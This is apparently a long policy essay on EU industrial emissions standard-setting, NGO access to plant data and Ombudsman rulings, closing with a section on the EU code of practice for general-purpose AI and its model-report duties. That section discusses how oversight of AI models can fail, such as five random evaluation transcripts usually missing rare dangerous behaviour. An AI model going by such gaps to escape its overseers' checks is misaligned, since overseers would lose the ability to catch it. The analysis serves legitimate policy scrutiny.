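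Releasing the data would have done commercial harm because a rival could use them to work out the plant's output, as with the rolling mill's energy use. At a typical 0.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of tiles, 12,000 tonnes of CO2 means about 80,000 tonnes of tiles. A rival could not work this out from the site's published total. If O'Reilly was right that these are emissions data, the law requires their release despite the commercial harm. The General Court did not have to decide this point in Rogesa because that case was not about sub-installations.

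### Whether the EEB's interest was public or private

Energy use and CO2 per tonne, the figures that the EEB most needed for the performance levels, do not count as emissions data under the reasoning in Rogesa. The EEB therefore had to show a specific public interest that outweighed the harm to the companies. It gave two: checking that the Commission had calculated free allowances from correct data, and contributing facts to the ceramics review, particularly on energy efficiency and decarbonisation.

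The European Commission described the second of these as "of private nature", because it concerned the EEB's own participation. It added that NGOs could already influence a BREF through the exchange of information and the Forum. It also warned that the EEB's argument could be applied without limit. In February 2023 the General Court had rejected a claim by the environmental law group ClientEarth that it needed documents to take part in a debate on environmental legislation. The court considered this too general to override an exception to disclosure. The Commission thought the same applied to the BREF review, an administrative procedure for which the courts require less openness than for lawmaking.

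O'Reilly answered that a non-profit organisation set up to protect the environment is not pursuing a private interest when it does so. She added that a seat in the working group did not mean the EEB had all the information it needed to contribute effectively. She distinguished the ClientEarth judgment because the Industrial Emissions Directive itself provides for environmental NGOs to take part in the exchange on BREFs. She wrote that access would prevent "an undue asymmetry of technical information" between the Commission and industry on one side and NGOs on the other.

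The word "private" is hard to defend for an organisation that the directive invites to take part. The Commission's worry about limits is more serious, because O'Reilly's reasoning would apply to every BREF review. An NGO could ask for the energy figures of one industry after another, and each release would also inform the companies' competitors. The EEB needed to examine the figures, but under the law on public access the Commission could only show them to it by publishing them.

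In its comments on the Commission's reply, the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) offered to accept documents with the production volumes blacked out, as long as it could see energy use and average greenhouse gas emissions per tonne. This would have protected the companies' output but disclosed their efficiency, which the General Court had treated as sensitive. Blacking out the plants' names would not have guaranteed success either, since Rogesa lost its case over anonymous graphs.

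Confidential access to the notifications would have suited both sides better. The 2024 rule now allows something similar in the working groups, but it appears to cover only information submitted to the BREF exchange. If so, it would not help with data that another part of the Commission holds under a different law.

### What the refusal cost in the ceramics review

By December 2023 the Commission had refused three times to release the documents. O'Reilly found maladministration and called the outcome "deeply regrettable", but she did not make a formal recommendation, because the Commission had already reconsidered at her request and reached the same conclusion. She informed two committees of the European Parliament. The Commission did not release any of the 24 documents.

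A court could have annulled the refusal. According to Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of climate legislation and court cases, the glassmaker Saint-Gobain persuaded the Court of Justice to annul a refusal in another dispute about free allowances. But the Commission had based that refusal on the need to protect an unfinished decision, so the judgment did not settle how much protection companies' commercial interests deserve. Going to court is also slow. Rogesa waited almost five years for a judgment and lost.

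The ceramics review was also moving slowly. The bureau reactivated the working group in May 2019, according to Lo Monaco's *Stato dei lavori* (2022). Ecoscienza's *Il BREF per un comparto ceramico più sostenibile* (2024) reports that the pandemic then caused considerable delays, and that the kick-off meeting took place in six online sessions in February 2021, with representatives of 21 European countries and four industry associations. The EEB made its request nine months later. It had been waiting for 21 months when the bureau issued its first draft in August 2023, and it told the Ombudsman that the delay might have made the data "virtually useless".

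That turned out to be too pessimistic. The revision of the directive led the bureau to update its draft, and the new version, the Joint Research Centre's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for the Ceramic Manufacturing Industry* (2024), is dated November 2024 on its cover. Comments were due by 28 February 2025, according to the European Commission (2025), and the final meeting followed a year later. The refusal did more damage than the delay. If the Commission had released the documents after O'Reilly's decision, the EEB would have had 14 months to use them in its comments on the updated draft, and it could also have submitted them in time to support a split view.

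Figures from 2014 to 2018 can still show what is possible, although operators could have objected that the data were out of date. If a roof tile plant used little energy per tonne in 2016, the equipment to achieve this already existed, and a working group would need a good reason to set a looser level ten years later.

None of this shows that the documents would have changed the ceramics levels. Only the Commission can find out, by comparing the levels with the performance of the best 10% of installations. It could also have checked the questionnaires itself, because its climate department held the notifications and its Seville bureau held the questionnaires. O'Reilly's inquiry was about public access and did not examine whether anyone had made the comparison.

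Energy and carbon remained contentious in the review. FuelsEurope, which represents fuel manufacturers, objected to the decarbonisation measures in the draft conclusions, arguing that emissions trading and two energy laws already regulated industries like ceramics adequately. The ceramics industry also wanted to avoid duplicating other EU laws, and asked for care in deciding whether electrification is an available technique or only an emerging one, according to zi-online's *Navigating the Ceramics Best Available Technique Reference Document Revision*. FuelsEurope's argument was awkward for the EEB to answer because the EEB could not see the emissions trading data, which should show how efficient the plants have become if trading makes further carbon rules unnecessary.

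The industry had expected the finished document in the first half of 2026. In early September 2026, EU-BRITE listed a final draft dated April 2026, but no new BAT conclusions. The August 2007 BREF was still the adopted version, more than seven years after the review began.

### The mining decisions of 2026

O'Reilly wrote in December 2023 that she was considering a strategic inquiry, a broader investigation on the Ombudsman's own initiative, into how the Commission interprets "environmental information" and "emissions into the environment". The inquiry seems never to have opened. When her successor, Teresa Anjinho, decided two cases on these questions in 2026, the only strategic inquiry she cited was an older one about the Commission's delays in handling requests for documents.

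Both cases concerned the Critical Raw Materials Act, a 2024 law that lets the Commission give mining and processing projects "strategic" status, which brings faster permits and easier access to finance. Applicants must show that they would monitor, prevent and minimise environmental harm. In both cases, the Commission argued that it could presume the applications were entirely confidential, as it can for companies' bids for public contracts.

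In the first case, an environmental campaigner had asked the Commission for the application of one mining project that failed to obtain strategic status. In *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, dated 12 March 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration. Her staff had inspected the 18 documents and found detailed information on the company's strategy and planning throughout, while the environmental information was general and gave no specific details of foreseeable emissions. The company had since applied again, so its commercial interests were still at stake. But Anjinho rejected the Commission's argument that information about emissions becomes merely prospective when an application fails, because the mine might go ahead without strategic status and its emissions would be the same.

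ClientEarth won the second case, which concerned 12 successful projects in the EU. The Commission had identified 51 documents from their applications, released one in full and four in part, and withheld the other 46. It accepted that emissions were foreseeable for the two projects that already had an environmental permit, but considered them hypothetical for the other ten. In the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission handled a request for public access*, dated 15 July 2026, Anjinho found maladministration. She rejected the comparison with public contracts because, in theory, every applicant can succeed. Much of the material treated as confidential was already on the websites of the companies or national authorities.

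She also set out a clearer test for emissions data than O'Reilly had. Emissions are foreseeable, rather than hypothetical, if the estimate comes from "a concrete assessment of objective data" and not from conjecture. The mining companies' estimates appeared to draw on independent experts, laboratory tests or experience at similar sites, and the Commission had relied on those estimates when it judged the projects sustainable.

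Anjinho went one step further than O'Reilly by issuing a formal recommendation, but the Commission can reject it and has until 15 October 2026 to reply. ClientEarth's lawyer Ilze Tralmaka overstated the Ombudsman's power by saying after the July finding that it "finally forces that information into the open" (ClientEarth's *Commission hid information of environmental impact on mining projects, EU watchdog finds* (2026)).

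Anjinho's test would help the EEB if it asked for the ceramics data again. Operators calculate a sub-installation's emissions from a real plant's measured or reported totals, using EU rules, so the results are closer to a concrete assessment than to conjecture. The test would not help with energy use per tonne, because that figure does not describe a release into the environment. To get the energy figures, which matter most to a working group on energy, the EEB would still have to persuade the Commission that the public interest outweighs the harm to the companies.

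## What NGO participants can do, and whether it changes the standards

### The first working groups

The first working groups met in May 1997, and by April 2000 the groups had finished only two BREFs, one on cement and lime and one on iron and steel. That month, two of the groups' NGO members, Joachim Lohse and Knut Sander, told a conference in Stuttgart that they doubted taking part had achieved much. Their paper is in the conference proceedings, Umweltbundesamt's *The Sevilla process* (2000).

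Lohse and Sander worked at Ökopol, an environmental research institute in Hamburg, and represented the EEB in five groups, including those for the two finished BREFs. They said the drafts relied mostly on industry data that left out both the best plants and those with abnormally high emissions. Some drafts called emissions "insignificant" although actual figures were easy to obtain. More than once, Lohse and Sander had to investigate the facts themselves, and sometimes had to win a political argument before the BREF included their findings.

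According to Lohse and Sander, some members and the Seville bureau often considered even ten reference plants, plus existing legal limits in one or more countries, too little evidence to establish an emission level. Yet a single old plant that could not adopt a technique could be enough to rule it out for the whole industry.

They also complained that the bureau circulated new drafts, apparently after informal talks with industry, that departed from what the group had agreed. The bureau did not point out the changes, so delegates had to search the whole document to check whether a contribution was still there. In some sectors the BREFs were so long and the deadlines so short that Lohse and Sander thought it "an illusion" to believe that NGOs had substantially influenced the final text.

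They were interested parties and did not name the emission levels or plants concerned, so readers cannot check their examples. They thought the data would have been even more selective without NGOs, and said the bureau and some governments had become much better at supplying NGOs with information.

Christian Hey of the EEB attributed the problem to the rules. In his paper for the same conference, he argued that environmental interests do well in technical committees only if the committee has a demanding mandate, they are adequately represented, the decision rules are fair, and a political body can correct the result. NGOs that have some influence but work under a mandate that favours industry risk a "participation trap", in which they keep resisting without achieving anything substantial.

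The groups had no formal decision rule. Hey said that "consensus" in practice meant what the mainstream wanted, and that a persistent opponent risked becoming an outsider whom everyone ignored. Sometimes a group settled on the mean of what its experts considered possible, so the number of seats each side held mattered even without a vote. For example, if ten industry experts think a plant can achieve 30 mg/Nm³ and one NGO expert thinks it can achieve 10, the mean is about 28, whereas giving each side equal weight would produce 20.

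Magnus Gislev, who handled the directive at the Commission and was speaking personally, said the Commission had never needed the members' agreement, because its duty was to report on the exchange. He accepted that split views reduce the value of a BREF, but thought watered-down political compromises would damage its credibility more. He considered industry's active involvement the key to success, and said the early groups had received too little information, particularly from government experts. UNICE, the European employers' federation, said industry had participated intensively despite fearing that the process would put it at a disadvantage.

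Several of the NGOs' demands have since become rules. The directive now names environmental NGOs as participants, and a committee of member states votes on the BAT conclusions, as Hey had proposed. The bureau must also explain how it handled each major comment, whereas in 2000 its representative said there were too many to answer individually. The NGOs may have contributed to these changes, but governments had their own reasons to want a vote once the conclusions became binding.

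### One delegate, several reviews

The NGOs' shortage of money has changed less. In 2000 their experts were working for almost no pay. The year before, the EEB had set aside a small budget for them from its general EU funding, but it could not afford normal consultancy fees and filled only some of its places in the working groups. Hey reported that some industries sent dozens of people.

Two decades later, ClientEarth's *Revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive* (2021) described much the same situation. Far too few NGOs could take part regularly, and the EEB did most of the work on behalf of the whole European NGO community.

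In 2026, reviews of ceramics, iron and steel, battery factories and surface treatment were all under way. For iron and steel alone, the EEB had to answer a questionnaire on 18 areas, including emissions, water and confidential business information. A steel association can assign a different specialist to each area, while an NGO may have one person to cover them all.

Travel has become less of an obstacle. The final meeting on ceramics was hybrid, according to the European Commission's *BREF News* (2026), so a delegate could join from Brussels. Because of the pandemic, the final meeting on steel processing took place entirely online, in sessions from 23 November 2020 to 4 February 2021 (European Commission's *BREF NEWS*, 2020). Online sessions save the cost of travelling to Seville, but ten weeks of them are hard to combine with another review, and delegates lose the chance to persuade officials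 during the breaks.

An NGO with so little time has to choose which points to dispute. If it doesn't object to an emission level, it may agree with the level, or nobody there may have had time to read that chapter.

ClientEarth wanted the Commission to create a dedicated fund for NGO participation, and pointed out that the Aarhus Convention requires governments to give environmental associations appropriate support. A fund would be useful, but critics could say that NGOs paid by the Commission are less free to criticise it. Fixing the sum for each review, and barring the Commission from withdrawing it over what an NGO said, would reduce that risk.

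The European Environmental Bureau has also proposed reducing the work. Its 2024 paper calls for a common document on techniques used in several industries, with default emission levels such as a maximum of 5 mg/Nm³ for dust. An industry could get a higher level only by showing a technical reason for it. NGOs and the bureau would no longer have to argue about the same filters in every group. But the default would shift the burden of proof to industries with unusual dust, so they would probably fight hard over the common document.

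### From written comments to the courts

Written comments are the cheapest means an NGO has, and they work best with figures from a real plant.

In 2018, during the review of the waste incineration standards, environmental groups published a report that included examples of plants with very low emissions. According to EEB's *Green groups demand apology from waste industry bully* (2018), Edmund Fleck, the president of the industry association ESWET, then emailed colleagues that the environmentalists were telling "lies". He suggested that participants in the talks "isolate" the campaigners and oppose anything they said. Fleck later described the email as spontaneous and emotional, and said he had not written it as ESWET's president.

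The email does not show that anyone followed the suggestion. But isolation is a serious threat in a group that works by consensus, because the others can easily treat a lone member's proposal as eccentric. ESWET's members supply incineration equipment, so the episode also casts doubt on the idea that equipment makers are the NGOs' natural allies.

If its comments fail, an NGO can ask for a split view and then argue its case in the Forum. NGOs can also use the Forum to raise problems that affect every review, as the EEB, a member since the first meeting in December 1996, did with confidentiality in January 2021.

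NGOs can seek publicity at any stage, but the timing determines whom it can influence. The EEB's (2021) article accusing steel companies of hiding energy and water data appeared on 4 February 2021, the last day of the working group's final meeting. That was too late to affect the discussions there, but governments still had to vote. Similarly, on 20 October 2016, the day the Forum gave its opinion on new standards for power plants, the EEB publicly urged governments not to delay them again, according to Agence Europe's *EEB calls on member states not to hold up adoption*. The Commission adopted the standards nine months later.

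Publicity had its clearest effect on procedure. In 2018 the Commission demanded that public servants lead government delegations, and the European Environmental Bureau credits this to Greenpeace's count of industry employees in the power plant group. The timing is consistent with that account, although the demand came three years after the count.

Complaints to the Ombudsman and lawsuits are slower. The EEB's request for ceramics data led to a finding of maladministration, but the EEB did not get the data. ClientEarth describes a Bulgarian case in which NGOs got the document they wanted, but too late. In August 2018 the environment minister allowed the Bobov Dol power station to burn waste as an experiment, without updating its permit or informing the public. Two NGOs asked for the minister's letter in February 2019 and received it in autumn 2020, after two court decisions in their favour.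 By then the plant had burned 78,000 tonnes of waste under the letter and had obtained a proper permit. That dispute was about applying the law to one plant rather than setting standards, but a working group would not wait 20 months for a document either.

### Walking out

The EEB has left BREF talks at least once. Its July 2021 statement on the chemical plant standards links to an article by ENDS Europe, an environmental news service, headlined "'Enough is enough': EEB walks out of BREF talks". The link appears next to the EEB's own article on steel processing, but the statement does not name the talks the EEB left, so they may or may not have been the ones on steel processing. However, the EEB later took part in the ceramics review and was still submitting comments on iron and steel in August 2026.

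An NGO that walks out puts little pressure on a working group, because agreement is easier without the main critic. It also loses the chance to question the data and reply to the operators. It does gain publicity, and it avoids lending its name to a result it rejects. Friends of the Earth had already walked out of the UK's national group on power plants.

On 1 October 2026 the EEB withdrew from the Critical Chemicals Alliance. The Commission launched the Alliance in January 2026 to identify the chemicals and production sites that are critical to Europe's economy and may deserve public support. The Alliance does not write BREFs or set emission levels, but it could affect them because, according to the EEB, it recommends more "flexibility" in applying the Industrial Emissions Directive to critical sites.

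EEB's *Industry in the driving seat of the EU’s Critical Chemicals Alliance*, which summarises a July 2026 report by the EEB and Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 293 members in the alliance, including 124 companies, 86 trade associations and 13 civil society organisations. The EEB said the Commission's industry department had agreed with Cefic, the chemical industry's association, that civil society would have no seat on the steering board. None of the 22 members who drafted the alliance's final report represented an environmental or public health organisation.

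The EEB also objected to the method, saying that a chemical could count as more critical because its production used a lot of energy or faced strict regulation. It said that more than three quarters of the 49 chemicals on the list are classified as hazardous. Euronews' *Green groups say EU-backed chemical alliance puts polluters first* (2026) reports that industry argues for support because high energy costs and Chinese competition threaten its survival, and that the July report disputed this claim. The Alliance was due to adopt its recommendations on 8 October, a week after the EEB left.

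Industry outnumbered civil society by 16 to 1 in the Alliance, which the EEB left. It had outnumbered NGOs by a similar ratio, 17 to 1, in the power plant group, yet the EEB has kept taking part in BREF reviews. The difference in rules seems to explain why. In a working group, an NGO has a legal right to take part, see most of the data, comment on the bureau's draft and record a dissent. In the Alliance, the EEB could attend meetings but had no part in writing the report, so it had less to lose by leaving.

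### What would count as evidence of influence

The Commission's 2020 evaluation of the directive found that it had not contributed significantly to the uptake of innovative techniques. It gave several reasons, including reviews that took 10 to 12 years, emission levels based on old data, and the small number of technology suppliers in the working groups. The last reason supports an old NGO complaint, which Lohse and Sander made in 2000. These findings come from a summary by Ricardo, a consultancy, in a 2021 survey for the Commission. Eurelectric's *Supporting contract for an assessment of options for the revision* reproduces the survey with the association's answers.

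These findings concern who is missing and how well the directive works. They do not show whether an NGO ever changed an emission level.

Split views might help answer that question, but a count of them would be easy to misread. Members write one only after losing an argument in the working group, so many split views from industry would suggest that the bureau had resisted industry. Few from NGOs could mean that the NGOs were satisfied, or that they lacked the data or staff to support a dissent.

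Comparing success rates would have similar problems. Suppose industry files twelve split views and NGOs file four, and a quarter of each lead to a change before the governments vote. The rates are equal, but industry has won three changes and the NGOs one. The NGOs may also have filed only their strongest cases. If so, an equal rate would suggest that they face a harder test.

Another approach would be to check whether BREFs written with an NGO expert were stricter than those written without one, since in the 1990s the EEB could send experts to only some of the groups. But the EEB probably chose the most polluting industries, where resistance to strict levels was also strongest. A simple comparison could therefore make NGOs look ineffective because they worked on the hardest cases.

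Tracing a particular piece of information is more convincing. Lohse and Sander said that some of the facts they had gathered appeared in the BREFs, although only after a dispute. This shows that an NGO can add evidence. In the chemical plant review, the EEB welcomed the new system for managing leaks but failed to get the mass flow thresholds removed. Governments may have wanted the leak system too, so it is unclear who was responsible for it.

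On this evidence, NGOs have probably made the information in BREFs more complete and helped to change the procedure. It is much less clear that they have lowered the upper ends of the ranges, which matter most to a plant.

### Eurelectric and ClientEarth on the same questions

Ricardo's survey, which closed in April 2021, asked industry and NGOs about options for revising the directive. Eurelectric and ClientEarth gave almost opposite answers on performance levels and confidential data.

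| Subject | Eurelectric | ClientEarth |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of binding performance levels on the use of energy, water and materials | No impact | Significant improvement |
| Untapped potential of binding levels and proper management of confidential data | Low | High |
| Confidential data | Should not be used to set binding levels | Excessive claims make decisions less transparent and efficient |
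| Changes needed | None to the law | Funding for NGOs, and balanced numbers or more weight for them |

Eurelectric also expected binding levels to raise consumer prices and reduce trade with countries outside the EU, which fits poorly with its first answer. Paperwork could raise costs without saving energy, but an effect on prices and trade suggests that at least some plants would have to change how they operate.

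The two organisations agreed on more than the table shows. A company that must meet a limit has as much reason as an NGO to want to see the evidence for it. Eurelectric wanted binding levels to be based on transparent data from reference plants, with detailed information about each plant. The EEB similarly complained about confidential data in the chemical plant review.

Eurelectric and ClientEarth differed on what should happen to data that a company will not disclose. Under Eurelectric's approach, the working group would ignore such data, so operators could prevent a strict binding level by claiming confidentiality for the figures from their best plants. ClientEarth wanted fewer confidentiality claims. Access under a signed confidentiality agreement, introduced in 2024, is a compromise between the two positions.

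The 2024 revision also made performance levels binding, so ClientEarth got more of what it wanted than Eurelectric did. This is weak evidence of NGO influence, because the Commission was already considering binding levels and ways to overcome confidentiality problems before either organisation replied.

### The case for the process as it is

Defenders of the present system can point to the power plant standards, where the main ceilings for large coal plants did not rise after the April 2015 draft, even though industry employees held just over half the seats.

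The requirement that emission levels be based on plant data is also a safeguard that does not depend on how many people the NGOs send. One NGO delegate with figures from a clean plant can achieve more than twenty engineers who only repeat that a limit is too expensive. Participants at the Stuttgart conference, who came from industry, governments and NGOs, generally considered the first BREFs to be of high quality.

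Industry's large presence in the working groups has practical benefits. Its engineers know why one plant performs better than another, and companies that have helped set a standard may be less likely to fight it afterwards. With a smaller industry delegation, a working group might write a stricter text but make more technical mistakes.

This is a good argument against judging the process by its membership list. It is a weaker answer to concerns about industry's control of the data, because the lone delegate first has to obtain the clean plant's figures.

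### Speaking time, conflicts of interest and consensus

In 2024, the European Environmental Bureau proposed changes to how the groups discuss and decide. If NGOs cannot have as many seats as industry, it wants them to have more speaking time at the kick-off and final meetings, including a regular right to reply to comments from industry and governments.

The ceramics meeting lasted five days and had about 130 participants. With seven hours of discussion a day, an equal share for each person would have been about 16 minutes. Dividing the time equally between governments, operators, equipment makers and NGOs would have given each group almost nine hours, which is more than one NGO delegate could use well. A right of reply is better because it lets the delegate respond to the points that matter. It might slow down a crowded meeting, but the bureau could limit each reply to two minutes.

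Industry could exploit a weakness in the proposed ban on operators' employees in government delegations. The EEB would exempt research institutes such as Ökopol, but Lohse and Sander were working for Ökopol when they represented the EEB, and the institute has also carried out a study for the German authorities. Ökopol does not profit from a lenient limit in the way a steel company does. Still, requiring every expert, including those nominated by NGOs, to declare their employer and recent clients would be easier to defend than exempting institutes that the EEB trusts.

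The EEB's proposal on consensus could harm NGOs more than it helps them. It would require governments, operators, equipment makers and NGOs to agree on critical decisions. Governments would settle their own position under the Council's majority rules. Competing industries would also have a say, for example waste incinerator operators when the group discusses cement kilns that burn waste.

This would prevent fifty operators from outweighing one NGO. But if every group had to agree, operators could block any level they disliked, whereas the bureau can now propose a strict level over their objections. Deadlock would usually help operators, because the old standards would stay in force until the working group agreed. The majority rule for governments would also be hard to apply, because many of the officials in a working group are engineers or permit writers with no authority to cast a political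 vote.

The EEB has also proposed that stricter interim conclusions apply automatically if the Commission has not published a revised BREF by August 2028. Existing levels would be tightened by an "improvement factor" that politicians would set. Operators would then have a reason to negotiate, because delay would no longer preserve the old limits. However, a uniform cut of, say, 20% takes no account of what a particular industry can achieve. Some plants could meet it without changing anything, while others might have no technique that would let them comply.

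## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: who wrote it and what developers must report

The EU regulates the most capable AI models in much the same way as it regulates factories. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets broad duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the versatile systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A code of practice spells out what these duties involve, as a BREF does for an industry, and companies, NGOs and officials all helped draft it. The companies again hold most of the evidence, which is evaluation data (the tests, settings, transcripts and results that developers or outside evaluators use to judge what a model can do).

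Unlike BAT conclusions, which are law, the code is voluntary, though a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code also sets no numerical limits comparable to emission levels. Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers define their own risk tiers and decide by their own criteria whether a model's risks are acceptable. Developers therefore could not loosen a limit by withholding data during the drafting. The data matter more afterwards, when the Commission checks a developer's judgement of its own model.

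### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, called for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, trade associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists these groups without giving a number for each, so it cannot be used for a count like Greenpeace's for power plants.

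The Seville bureau writes BREFs itself, but the AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups and write the code. There were 13 experts, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and their chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety and security chapter.

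The final code came out on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting, while the chemical plant review took 58 months. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the working groups began discussing it four days later. Participants had 27 days, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft and 19 days to comment on the third, which appeared on 11 March 2025, whereas members of a BREF group have at least eight weeks. A fast process avoids relying on old evidence, but short deadlines are hardest on NGOs with few staff.

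Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs because they were the code's main addressees, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The first workshop was due on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and the Commission scheduled a fourth round for late March 2025. Participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the wider process.

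### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the code's drafting. It draws on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on companies' confidential lobby papers.

Unlike in the power plant group, industry did not dominate by numbers. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops, so there were probably just over 30 developers, or about 8% of the total. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed".

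The NGOs complained about access. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend the developers' workshops. Before working group meetings, they submitted questions through an online platform where other participants could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. The AI Office did plan to let some of them speak, and the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* promised invitations to "a balanced set of stakeholders".

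Sources also told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops. If so, the Commission failed to provide the one safeguard it had offered against private lobbying of the chairs. It could disprove the claim by publishing the minutes and showing when it sent them.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends fundamental rights, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. The head of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up later to find allies. Greenpeace, by contrast, had been able to work from a membership list. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but other groups stayed because they feared the code would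 be weaker without them.

The campaigners objected to the Commission's consultants too. Wavestone, a French firm, was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. Intellera, an Italian firm, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The third contractor, the Brussels think tank Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies among its paying members. According to insiders, the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A biased summary could have affected what the chairs read, but Corporate Europe Observatory cited no example. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. In June 2025 the campaigners announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the contracts (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted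 consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

### What the Commission, the chairs and the developers replied

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He told Kroet that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe the developers' workshops as additional to the meetings open to everyone.

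A better defence of the workshops is that developers have to carry out the code and the chairs needed to know what was technically feasible, just as the Seville bureau needs to hear from a plant's engineers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. These points justify holding the workshops, but not withholding their minutes from the other participants.

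The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chairs' statement on publication, which does not address the complaint about access. The chairs said they had taken in several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had made "difficult trade-offs". They considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

Developers thought the drafts asked too much of them. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued in their lobby papers that it went beyond the AI Act. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. But ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering it down. Opposition from both sides is poor evidence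 that the chairs found the right balance, because each side would have had reason to complain about almost any text.

Developers could also exert pressure by refusing to sign, an option factory operators lack. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to do so unless the text changed significantly. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, which weakened the threat. But everyone in the negotiations knew that the Commission would have little use for a code that most of the leading developers rejected.

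### What changed between the drafts

Developers got what they wanted on at least one safety duty. The second draft required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft moved it to a list of risks "for potential consideration". The final version of the safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, although developers must consider "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk.

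The text became weaker here, unlike in most of the power plant review, and it did so in the way two companies had requested. The chairs may have had their own reasons, because they understood the Act to cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company can discriminate against job applicants on a large scale with a much simpler model. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from the same source, but not that they persuaded the chairs.

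Someone at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back on external evaluation, though far less than on copyright. The person did not say whether this had changed the wording. The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, requires independent evaluators to test a model before its release, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. A developer could abuse the second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would then have to consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks were acceptable, but it would make that decision itself.

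Earlier drafts of the code required developers to check third-party datasets for copyright problems, but the third draft only required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

### The model report

A signatory must give the AI Office a "model report" by the time it puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report has to include:

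- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an explanation of the tests, the scoring and the methods used to bring out the model's full abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
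- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

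A developer that has signed the code cannot withhold a relevant test result by calling it confidential, as the steel companies could with their energy data. But it has much influence over which tests to run and which results are relevant, so the AI Office depends on the developer's judgement as well as its honesty.

The random samples provide a partial check, because a reader may notice behaviour that the developer's scoring missed. But five samples will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of test runs, the chance that five random transcripts include at least one such run is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 100 transcripts the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. The AI Office's right to request additional transcripts therefore matters much more than the minimum in the report. Developers must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding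 of a risk, but the AI Office relies on them to identify it, because they are the ones who have read the transcripts.

Signatories report serious incidents separately. An initial report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports include the chain of events and the developer's response. The AI Office could learn from them about a failure that no evaluation had predicted, though the developer's own records will usually be the main evidence.

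The code has also caused a dispute over energy data. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code, which is voluntary, seems to exempt developers from this legal duty in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission why it could not assess individual parts, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

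### What the Commission can demand, and what it must keep secret

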